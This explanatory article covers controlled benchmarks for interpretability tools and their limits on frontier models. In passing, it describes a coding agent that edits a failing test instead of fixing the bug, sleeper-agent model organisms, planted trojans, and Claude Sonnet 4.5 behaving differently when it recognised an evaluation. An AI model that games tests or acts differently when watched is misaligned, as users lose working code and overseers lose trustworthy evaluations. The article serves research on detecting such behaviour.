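# Controlled synthetic benchmarks for interpretability tools and what they show about frontier models in use

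## What a controlled benchmark is and what it is used for

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. An *interpretability method*, or tool, is a procedure that uses a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) to explain or predict its behaviour. A *controlled benchmark* is a test for such tools in which the designers fix the inputs, the task and the *ground truth* (a right answer known independently of the tool), then score the tool's output against the ground truth.

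Researchers mostly use controlled benchmarks to compare methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB* because new methods often come with ad hoc evaluations whose metrics may not generalise, which leaves it unclear whether a new method is an advance. Auditors also want to see a tool succeed where they can check its results before they use it to judge whether a deployed model has some hidden tendency. A toy task only has to separate two methods to rank them, but to justify trust in the winner on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), it has to resemble that model's real work in whatever respects affect the tool.

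### Why the tools need tests of their own

Developers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. As a result, there is no written record of the algorithm the model runs. Suppose a tool reports that a model added 13 and 25 by adding the units before the tens. Anyone can check that 38 is the right answer, but there is no record of the model's method to check the report against. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, identify this as the basic difficulty in validating methods for finding a network's algorithm.

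Judging an interpretation by its plausibility is a poor substitute for checking it against a known answer. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that two popular kinds of tool yield plausible interpretations of networks at initialisation, before any training. These are sparse autoencoders (explained below) and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. An untrained network has learned nothing, so the interpretation cannot describe something it learned. A researcher who ran the tool only on the trained model would see a sensible result and have no reason to doubt it. The paper also warns of an illusion of understanding when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution of inputs that produced it.

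Publication habits make this worse. Barez and colleagues observe that papers often demonstrate how understandable a method's outputs are and pay less attention to whether those outputs match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. As a remedy, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that claims be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them to be wrong. "This part of the network is involved with names" is hardly falsifiable, but a specific prediction is, such as "Overwriting this part's output with the one from that other sentence will switch the answer from Mary to John."

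A benchmark cannot settle whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth, a question Barez and colleagues leave open. A researcher can describe the same circuit as a routing of attention between words or as a decomposition of weight matrices, and several descriptions may fit the same causal evidence. If so, the benchmark's designer partly chooses what counts as a correct answer, and should state the level of description at which the tool has to be right.

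### One sentence, taken apart

Most of the field's vocabulary fits on a single example:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to

A competent English speaker continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification, to study GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. A simple algorithm solves it: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also lists practical reasons why the task suits a controlled test. The right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), so scoring is easy, and the template varies along controlled dimensions such as names, places and objects.

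However, because this sentence is well known, a language model being tested as an interpretability tool may give a good answer about it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which GPT-5, when asked, describes the mechanism that Wang and colleagues proposed, though it credits the wrong organisation.

A *component* is a part of the model that an experimenter can change separately. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose usual components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which transform the information at each position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Every component adds its output to a shared running sum, the residual stream, from which later components read. Because the outputs are added together, it is practical to remove or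 replace one and let the rest of the computation proceed.

A *circuit* is the subset of components and connections said to carry out a given task. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues propose, some heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads attend less to "John". Those heads then copy the name they do attend to, "Mary", into the output. Additional heads support or oppose this main process.

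To find or check a circuit, researchers need a *counterfactual input*, a changed version of the sentence that reveals which internal differences alter the output. If the second clause becomes "Mary gave an apple to", the right answer becomes "John". If it becomes "Bob gave an apple to", there is no single right answer, because no name occurs twice. The experimenter can also keep the structure and change both names throughout, replacing Mary with Alice and John with Tom. A head that encodes only "the repeated name came second" carries the same information in this last version as in the original, but a head that encodes the name itself does not. The choice of counterfactual therefore largely defines the task, as Mueller and colleagues stress. For example, if the changed sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses the right name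 over a random name, not how it comes to produce a name at all.

*Activation patching*, also called interchange intervention, puts the pair of sentences to work:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record its scores for "Mary" and "John". These raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, are logits.
2. Run it on the version in which Mary does the giving, and save the output of one attention head.
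3. Run the original sentence again, overwrite that head's output with the saved one, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Compare the logits with those from the first run.

If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks or reverses, the head's output carries information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer. If the gap doesn't change, the head probably doesn't matter here, though this conclusion has important caveats.

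*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so they replace the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Each reference sentence has three unrelated names. Ordinary sentences in this task all repeat a name, so averaging over them would preserve the information that some name is a duplicate, which is part of what the experimenter wants to remove.

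*Faithfulness* measures how much of the full model's behaviour on the task a proposed circuit reproduces. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and looks at what is left. In the form that Mueller and colleagues adopt,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a score for the task (for this sentence, take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"), N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. With invented numbers: if the whole network scores 4, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, then f = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated shell. Wang and colleagues use the plain difference between circuit and network instead of a ratio, so a reader who compares faithfulness figures across papers should check the formula first.

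High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as a thought experiment from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. A tool that finds only one of them gets perfect faithfulness but misses half the mechanism. The omission shows up only when the circuit it found is ablated and the model still performs the task using the other. Wang and colleagues call the missing property completeness. Testing it fully would require trying every subset of the circuit's components, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the circuit's size.

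Single interventions also leave uncertainty about the circuit. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) notes that the effect of a patch can flow through dormant or parallel pathways, and that an ablation with no effect may mean that many components share the function. When the true circuit is known, evaluators can score a tool by counting the connections it found, missed and wrongly included.

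Another common tool in the literature is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few of them. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which a feature is active and label it, for example as "repeated name". Gupta and colleagues caution that features can be readable and reconstruct the activations well without being the variables the model uses in its computation.

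### Three sources of ground truth

A trained model has no answer key, so benchmark designers have to supply one. They have three main ways to do this, and each produces an answer key for a different question.

One way is to build the mechanism into a small model. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, consists of small networks trained to follow prescribed circuits, including a simplified one for the Mary-and-John task. The answer key is then a list of components. A circuit-finding tool is right if it returns that list, and it becomes feasible to check whether the tool found every component. The drawback is that the model is made for the test and performs only one task.

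Another kind of controlled benchmark takes a model trained for ordinary purposes and gives it a simple task from a template. MIB works this way, and so does RAVEL, which tests whether methods can separate the attributes a model stores about an entity, such as a city's country and its language. The designers don't know the circuit, but they know the task well enough to predict how the answer should change if a tool has located the right thing. For example, if a tool has found where the model stores "which name is the repeated one", patching this location from the sentence in which Mary gives the apple should change the answer to "John". The benchmark measures how often such predictions come true, or how faithful a proposed circuit is. This provides evidence about a real model, but the answer key is indirect, so the gaps in faithfulness are again a problem.

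The third source is further training. Designers fine-tune an existing language model (train it further on data they choose) until it shows a known behaviour, then test whether a tool can uncover that behaviour. Researchers call the resulting model a *model organism*. In the running example, designers might fine-tune a model to name the giver instead of the receiver whenever the sentence mentions a store. Safety researchers are more interested in cases such as the sleeper agent, a model whose deceptive behaviour stays hidden from standard behavioural tests. The answer key for a model organism describes what the model does and when, but it need not identify the components responsible, so a tool can pass without locating a mechanism.

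A planted behaviour may be easy to find by talking to the model, so scores need a *black-box baseline*, the result someone can get from the model's inputs and outputs alone. *Pando* (2026) shows how to make this comparison when the answer key is a known decision rule. One language model receives a few labelled queries, with or without an interpretability tool's output, and proposes a rule. A second language model uses that rule to make predictions on inputs the first has not seen. The tool is useful if its output makes those predictions more accurate than the labelled queries alone do.

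### The distance to ordinary use

All this is quite different from how people now use language models. A coding agent, for example, is a model that works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. A user might ask one to fix a failing test and find, twenty minutes later, that the test passes only because the agent changed the test and left the bug in place. The user would then want to know why the agent did that.

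| | Mechanism built into a small model | Template task in an ordinary model | Behaviour planted by fine-tuning | A coding agent's working session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Tiny: 6 layers of 4 heads for the Mary-and-John model of Gupta and colleagues | 117 million to 8 billion parameters in the models of Mueller and colleagues | An existing language model that the designers can afford to fine-tune | Often a frontier model, of undisclosed size |
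| Length of input | A short sequence of tokens | A sentence or a short question | A prompt or a conversation | Files, command output and all earlier steps |
| Tasks at once | One | One | One planted behaviour on top of everything else the model does | Several, interleaved: reading, planning, editing, following instructions |
| Who writes the input | A program | The designers, through a template | The designers, or whoever is investigating the model | The user, the authors of the files, and the model itself |
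| Tools | None | None | Usually none | Editor, command line, test runner, sometimes the web |
| What counts as a right answer | The list of components in the circuit | The predicted effect of an intervention, often on a one-token answer | A correct account of the planted behaviour | No agreed key: passing tests show that the code runs, not why the agent wrote it |

Some of these differences stop the methods from working. Patching needs two inputs that match at every position except where the experimenter changed something, such as replacing "Mary" with "John". If the experimenter changes one line in a file that a coding agent reads, the agent's next command may differ, then the output of that command, and so on, until hardly any position in one session corresponds to a position in the other. There is also no obvious pair of tokens whose logits could serve as the score m. Other differences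 may be harmless. A probe reads activations in the same way whether the text before them is fifteen words long or fifteen thousand, but whether it still reads the same property in the longer text has to be tested.

The control is deliberate because it supplies the answer key, and each step towards the right-hand column of the table tends to make that key vaguer. Wang and colleagues also defend narrow studies by comparing them to biology, where close work on one species leads to discoveries that hold well beyond it. They expect that studying a clearly defined task in a single model will reveal phenomena that are likely to occur more broadly.

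In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a proposal for a competition on olympiad-level mathematics, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) grant that RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB help researchers to develop better methods. But they argue that the "highly controlled settings" of these benchmarks limit what they contribute to understanding the behaviour of frontier models. Whether this criticism is fair depends on *transfer*, meaning whether a result found with one set of prompts, one model or one behaviour holds for another. The most important case is transfer to the *deployment setting*, where users bring their own inputs, sessions run long and the model's actions have real consequences.

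## Deciding what a benchmark result can show

The usual case for an interpretability tool starts from a good score on a controlled benchmark and ends with a frontier model. It takes three claims to get there:

1. The tool recovers the known structure in the benchmark.
2. It would also recover the structure of ordinary models, which nobody trained with the test in mind.
3. In a frontier model, its output explains behaviour on the tasks that people set.

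The score is direct evidence about the first claim only. The second and third are predictions, and each depends on an assumption that the benchmark doesn't test. The uncertainty also adds up, so a reader who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim 80% if the previous one is true, should give all three together about 51%.

### What each link assumes

The first link assumes that the answer key is correct and that a tool can score well only by finding the structure. Either assumption can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained their InterpBench networks so that components outside the prescribed circuit would not affect the network's output, then checked this by ablation. Only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced a component's output with its average, but some components outside it also mattered when they replaced the output with zero. They concede that the circuits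 may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. If the key is wrong about a component, a tool that reports it correctly loses marks. A tool can also gain marks without finding the structure, as when GPT-5 describes the Mary-and-John circuit from memory.

The second link assumes that ordinary models resemble the benchmark model in the respects the tool relies on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer some evidence for this in *SynthSAEBench*. Their benchmark generates artificial activations from known feature directions, so they can compare what an SAE learns with the truth. They list five findings about SAEs on real language models that recur on the artificial data. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a nested series of dictionaries, recover features well even though they reconstruct the activations poorly, and SAEs do badly as probes.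 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to real models. This is better evidence than showing that the activations are similar, because it compares how the tools behave. But researchers already knew the five patterns, and the benchmark's settings were chosen to produce realistic training behaviour. It would be more convincing if the benchmark led to a new prediction about SAEs that a later experiment on a real model confirmed.

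The third link assumes that a correct finding about a model's internals also explains what the user wants explained. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and models that act as agents. In the case of the coding agent that edited a test and left the bug in place, a tool might correctly find that the agent's activations represent "this test is failing". The user already knew the test was failing, and still doesn't know why the agent changed it.

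*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what a test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot directly observe traits such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. These benchmarks measure what models can do, so the figures don't describe interpretability benchmarks, but the design problem is similar. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% define what they measure, and 47.8% of those definitions are contested. In 53.4% of the papers, there is evidence that the benchmark measures what it was meant to. Only 31.2% compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks.

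Bean and colleagues also warn about reusing convenient material. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, and the score will not predict how a model handles larger ones. The single-token answers of the Mary-and-John task are similarly convenient, and a tool can do well on them without being tested on answers that develop over several sentences.

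### Failing an easy test

Designers often defend a toy benchmark as an easy case, arguing that a tool that fails on it will also fail on anything harder. On this view, failure is enough to reject a tool, even though passing proves little about whether it will work on harder cases.

Gupta and colleagues admit that results on their small, single-task networks may not represent larger models. They nevertheless call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and say that methods which cannot find accurate circuits there "will not give faithful results in SOTA language models". (Best case might be a clearer name, since the argument needs these networks to be easier than real ones.)

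SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. The artificial data are built to satisfy this hypothesis, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE architecture that fails even on these data has "little hope on real LLMs".

In Pando's models, the input fields that decide the answer line up neatly with tokens. This helps some methods and is unlikely to happen in a real audit, so here too, a method's success deserves less trust than its failure.

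A tool's failure on a benchmark is evidence that it would fail on frontier models if any tool that works on frontier models would certainly work on the benchmark. The benchmark must therefore be easier in every respect the tool depends on, but a small model can be harder in some respects. InterpBench's networks have very small gradients, which may handicap methods that use gradients to estimate a component's importance. Gupta and colleagues also left SAEs out of their evaluation because the networks had too few features to give a meaningful result.

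SynthSAEBench may be too hard in one respect. It estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. If real models of that size have fewer features, an SAE has to deal with more overlap on the benchmark than in practice.

We can be more confident that a test is easy when its designers give the tool something it would lack in real use. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) comes close to doing this. The researchers plant trojans, hidden bugs that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input, and judge a tool by whether it helps people discover them. The benchmark has 12 trojans of three types. The researchers tested 16 attribution and saliency tools on data containing the trigger, which a real investigator would not know. The tools still often failed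 to identify the bug, and they would be unlikely to do better without this help.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks* also explains why tools that analyse a network's behaviour on a particular dataset seldom find unknown bugs. They can reveal only features that the user thought to sample. The benchmark's other tools, which synthesise inputs, did better but still had plenty of room for improvement. For a frontier model in use, the worrying input may be one that nobody anticipated, so whether a tool can find unknown bugs seems a fairer standard than whether its explanations look sensible.

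### Neuroscience methods on a known processor

Neuroscientists also lack known correct answers against which to check their methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried their field's methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

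First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as an interpretability researcher ablates a component, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some transistors, however, were necessary for just one game. The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, and none is specific to a game, but a researcher without the circuit diagram might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

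Next they looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few tracked it strongly, but they knew from the design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. They also used Granger causality, which infers that one region influences another if past activity in the first helps to predict activity in the second. With it they correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (both hold values during a calculation), but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the opposite direction.

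Each method produced results that resembled published findings about brains. Jonas and Kording could tell how misleading these results were only because the processor's design was known. They compared the results with the account of a processor that engineering students learn and judged that the results fell well short of it, but they did not give a numerical score.

Jonas and Kording also argue from an easy case. The chip has one type of transistor, behaves deterministically and gives the experimenter full access, so they doubt that methods that fail on it could explain a brain. They still warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The chip was a hard case in at least one respect, because starting a game uses many of its functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical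 operation. A template task such as Mary-and-John is meant to achieve this kind of isolation in a language model, but a coding agent's session is more like starting Donkey Kong, in that it uses many functions at once.

### How much one result should change a belief

A working tool sometimes fails a benchmark and a useless one sometimes passes, so what a result shows depends on how often each happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 tools work on frontier models, and that 90% of those 30 pass a benchmark, as do 60% of the other 70. Then 27 working tools and 42 others pass, so a tool that passes has a 27 in 69 chance of working, or about 39%. Three working tools and 28 others fail, so a tool that fails has a 3 in 31 chance of working, or about 10%.

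The failure is more informative here, because a useless tool is four times as likely as a working one to fail (40% against 10%) but a working tool is only one and a half times as likely to pass. In general,

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the tool works ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't).

Now suppose that some artefact of the benchmark, such as unusually small gradients, makes working tools pass only 60% of the time. Both groups pass equally often, and the result says nothing. If the artefact is worse still, failing becomes a point in the tool's favour. The table starts from the same 30% each time:

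| Working tools that pass | Other tools that pass | Chance that a tool works, after a pass | Chance that a tool works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

The last row describes the benchmark that an auditor would want. Tools that work can pass it easily, and its designers have blocked other ways to pass, for example by choosing a task that a language model cannot answer from memory. Nobody knows the real percentages, since few tools have a settled record on frontier models. But anyone who treats a failure as decisive is claiming that the first column is close to 100%, and should explain why.

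### Practical tasks as the standard

Much of machine learning progresses by raising benchmark scores. A developer who raises a model's score on a coding test may not know why a change helped, but a model that writes better code is roughly what the developer wanted. A higher score on an interpretability benchmark is a less reliable sign of progress. Ordinary training doesn't reveal which algorithm a model has learned, and a model forced to learn a known algorithm may not resemble anything ordinary training would produce. Researchers therefore have to scrutinise a good score as they would any other experimental result, by looking for other explanations and deciding in advance what would refute the claim. Google DeepMind's team likewise says that rigour comes mainly from a scientific mindset, and it no longer regards methods that use a model's internals as inherently more rigorous than those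 that don't.

The team's remedy is to test tools on practical problems in capable models. Each project should have a *North Star*, a goal such as detecting deception in future AI systems, and a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researcher that the project had moved closer to its goal.

The team reached this view partly through its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but later found that it could not tell how useful a reduction in error was. It learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, and the results on several of them were disappointing.

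This standard gives reason to doubt many controlled benchmarks. The team advises against open-ended exploration of toy models, GPT-2 small or purpose-built model organisms, because a researcher may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". But it doesn't rule out using them for testing. In one proxy task it recommends, a model is given a hidden goal, and researchers who don't know the goal try to extract it. The team asks researchers to show convincingly how such a test relates to the real aim, and to compare their method with simple ones such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought.

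Several critics think this gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of understanding networks fully and points to progress in finding simple, faithful circuits. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental work.

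*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises an objection that bears more directly on scoring. It distinguishes learning how a model works from improving some practical measure, and predicts that a field which tries to reward both will end up rewarding the second. Its example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations. The tool's developers warn that it could describe structure that the activations do not contain. Such a tool might do well on a practical task by inferring the right answer, yet give a false account of what the model computed. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to be warned of a problem, but anyone who claims that the tool explains the model's behaviour needs a test that would catch the false account.

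### Checking the score itself

A proxy task can also stop measuring progress toward its goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Researchers have little reason to suspect a gap like this while scores keep improving. The team recommends that they check for such gaps regularly, but it doesn't say who should check, how often, or what should count as a warning.

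In the team's leading example, Anthropic's tests found a suspiciously low rate of misaligned behaviour, 0%, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and chose its actions accordingly. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They might not have looked further if the first result had been a more ordinary 3%.

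*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrates a more systematic check. SAEBench is the standard collection of scores for SAEs on real language models. Its scores are indirect because nobody knows those models' true features. Chanin points out that even an indirect score, if it is sound, should not get worse as the SAE trains, should barely change when only the random seed changes, and should agree with the known truth on artificial data.

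Two of the six scores that Chanin audited fail several of these conditions. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learned a misleading association, for example because every doctor in its training data was male. The score measures how much of the bias disappears after researchers remove the SAE features most associated with the misleading attribute. With 500 features removed, the score fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training made the SAE worse. On SynthSAEBench, the score was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many features were removed.

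The other score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing the features tied to one category damages the probe for that category more than the probes for others. It also fell during training. When Chanin removed 50 features and repeated the measurement on a single SAE with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. The corresponding figure was 0.2% for the most reliable score in the audit, which is based on probes trained on 113 datasets.

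Small differences between tools are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and examined 34 metrics. Only seven could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction, which Google DeepMind's team had found hard to interpret. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so a single run would have produced a winner by chance. Comparisons based on a single run may be common. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

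The audit also weakens part of the case for SynthSAEBench, because two of the five findings that SynthSAEBench reproduces concern performance on SAEBench. Artificial data cannot check two of the six scores, because those two need natural-language concepts, which the artificial features lack. For the other four, agreement with the truth on artificial data is good evidence about real models only if the second link holds.

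## Building a model whose mechanism is known

Whether success on a benchmark carries over to ordinary models depends partly on how its designers got the answer key. They can be most certain of a key they wrote themselves before the model existed.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer without training. Users write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position in the text separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

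One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the right output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr converts it into weights in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
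3. Translate each node separately into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-built blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the marks and the running fraction. One MLP computes the marks and one attention head averages them. The layers have to alternate, starting with attention, so the network also contains an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing.

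Because the network is compiled, a researcher who trains a probe to find the marks knows exactly which dimension they occupy and which layer writes them there. But the network is a poor substitute for a trained one. Gupta and colleagues point out that in compiled transformers most weights and activations are zero, no features overlap, and the task uses only a small portion of the activations. Trained models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and much of the difficulty of interpreting them lies in separating features that share dimensions. A tool doesn't face this difficulty in a compiled network, and it might even find the circuit just by listing the components with any nonzero weights, which would be useless on a trained model.

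Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this and froze all the other weights. The loss had one term for the final output and another for each layer's output, to keep the compressed network close to the original computation. The network that counts "x" tokens could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. At 8 dimensions, the variables it needed mostly had their own dimensions, while the position markers overlapped. The inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which don't affect the answer, had disappeared.

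Lindner and colleagues also compressed a compiled network that sorts numbers. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean that they point the same way). The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a quantity along a single dimension. The answer key therefore described a mechanism that the network no longer used, even though the researchers had trained only one matrix and penalised departures from the original. A designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. The researchers advise treating evaluations on compiled models as a minimum bar, not as a full validation of a tool.

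### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues note that compression also leaves the idle components in place. For InterpBench, they instead use the compiled network as a specification and train a new, larger transformer to compute the same outputs by the same algorithm. A network trained only to match the outputs could learn a different algorithm, so they also patch activations during training, an existing technique called *interchange intervention training*.

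The designers first assign each variable in the program to one or more components of the network. During training they pick a base input b and a source input s. They run the program on b, but give one variable V the value it takes on s. They do the same with the assigned components in the network, then compare the two outputs:

L(interchange) = Σ Loss( P(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) )

P is the program, N is the network, Π(V) is the set of components assigned to V, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. A low loss means the assigned components carry the right information and the rest of the network uses it correctly.

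This loss never tests the components that have no variable assigned to them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose, with invented values, that the network adds up the outputs of its components. The circuit's component, A, outputs 3x + 2. The other two, B and C, output x and −x, so they cancel out. The table takes x = 1 as the base input and x = 5 as the source:

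| | A | B | C | Network's output | Output it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch A | 17 | 1 | −1 | 17 | 17 |
| Patch B | 5 | 5 | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| Patch C | 5 | 1 | −5 | 1 | 5 |

Interchange intervention training covers only the first two rows, where the network is perfect. A tool that reported that B and C influence the output would be correct, but evaluators who relied on the key would count that report as an error.

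Gupta and colleagues' *strict* version adds a loss for the other two rows:

L(strictness) = Σ Loss( y, N(b; U ← s) )

where U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct output for b. The outputs 9 and 1 now add to the loss, so training pushes B and C towards having no effect. A further term is the usual loss on the network's output without any patch.

One of InterpBench's 86 networks performs a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. The other 85 run small programs that, for example, remove repeated tokens or flag spam by keyword. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until, on validation inputs, patching a component in the circuit always had the prescribed effect and patching one outside it never changed the output. When they trained networks without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

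They added 69 of the networks after the evaluation, and some of these fall slightly short of 100%. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs reaches 99.6% on the second measure. They also changed the strictness loss for these later networks. The original loss patched one outside component at a time, so another outside component could learn to compensate for the patch. The new version patches a random set of outside components together, including each with a probability of 50%.

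The answer key treats each attention head as one unit, so it doesn't specify which part of the head performs the computation. In the Mary-and-John network, each step of the circuit occupies an entire layer, so the key can show that a tool found the right layer, but not the right head.

### How realistic the trained networks are

To judge realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning. For the task of counting "x" tokens, they measured how far the histogram of each network's weights diverged from the natural network's histogram. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one (0 would mean identical histograms).

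They also compared how the networks respond to ACDC, a circuit-finding method that removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. At each threshold, they ablated whatever ACDC had discarded and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the strictly trained networks' accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the natural networks' accuracy, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

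Networks trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer to the natural ones on both checks, at 0.12 and 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a claim, though we might expect a network to lose some realism when it is forced to have a clean circuit. A bigger limitation is that the natural networks are also toys, each trained on a single short task. The checks show that InterpBench networks resemble those trained in the ordinary way on such tasks, but a language model is trained on something very different.

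Gupta and colleagues also measured the effects of components in GPT-2 small on the original Mary-and-John task. Patching a component of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, though some components outside had larger effects than some inside. These averages omit the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study. Patching it changed the answer 99.9% of the time. In InterpBench's network for the simplified task, patching the median component in the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, and patching any component outside it did so at most 0.1% of the time. The mechanism in GPT-2 small may be more spread out or more redundant, and InterpBench's training procedure is designed to remove both properties.

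### A ranking of methods and two reasons for caution

With a known circuit, evaluators can grade a tool's list of connections directly. The list depends on how strict the tool's settings are, so Gupta and colleagues use a score that covers the whole range of settings. It can be read as the chance that the tool ranks a true connection above a false one. They ran five methods on the 16 main networks:

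| Method | How it finds the circuit | Result against ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests connections one at a time by intervening on them | – | – |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | Learns which components it can mask | Worse (p ≈ 0.0004) | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns which connections it can mask | Slightly worse (p ≈ 0.03) | 54% |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of every patch at once from gradients | Much worse (p ≈ 0.00006) | 91% |
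| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Smooths the estimate by using gradients at several points | No significant difference (p ≈ 0.10) | 56% |

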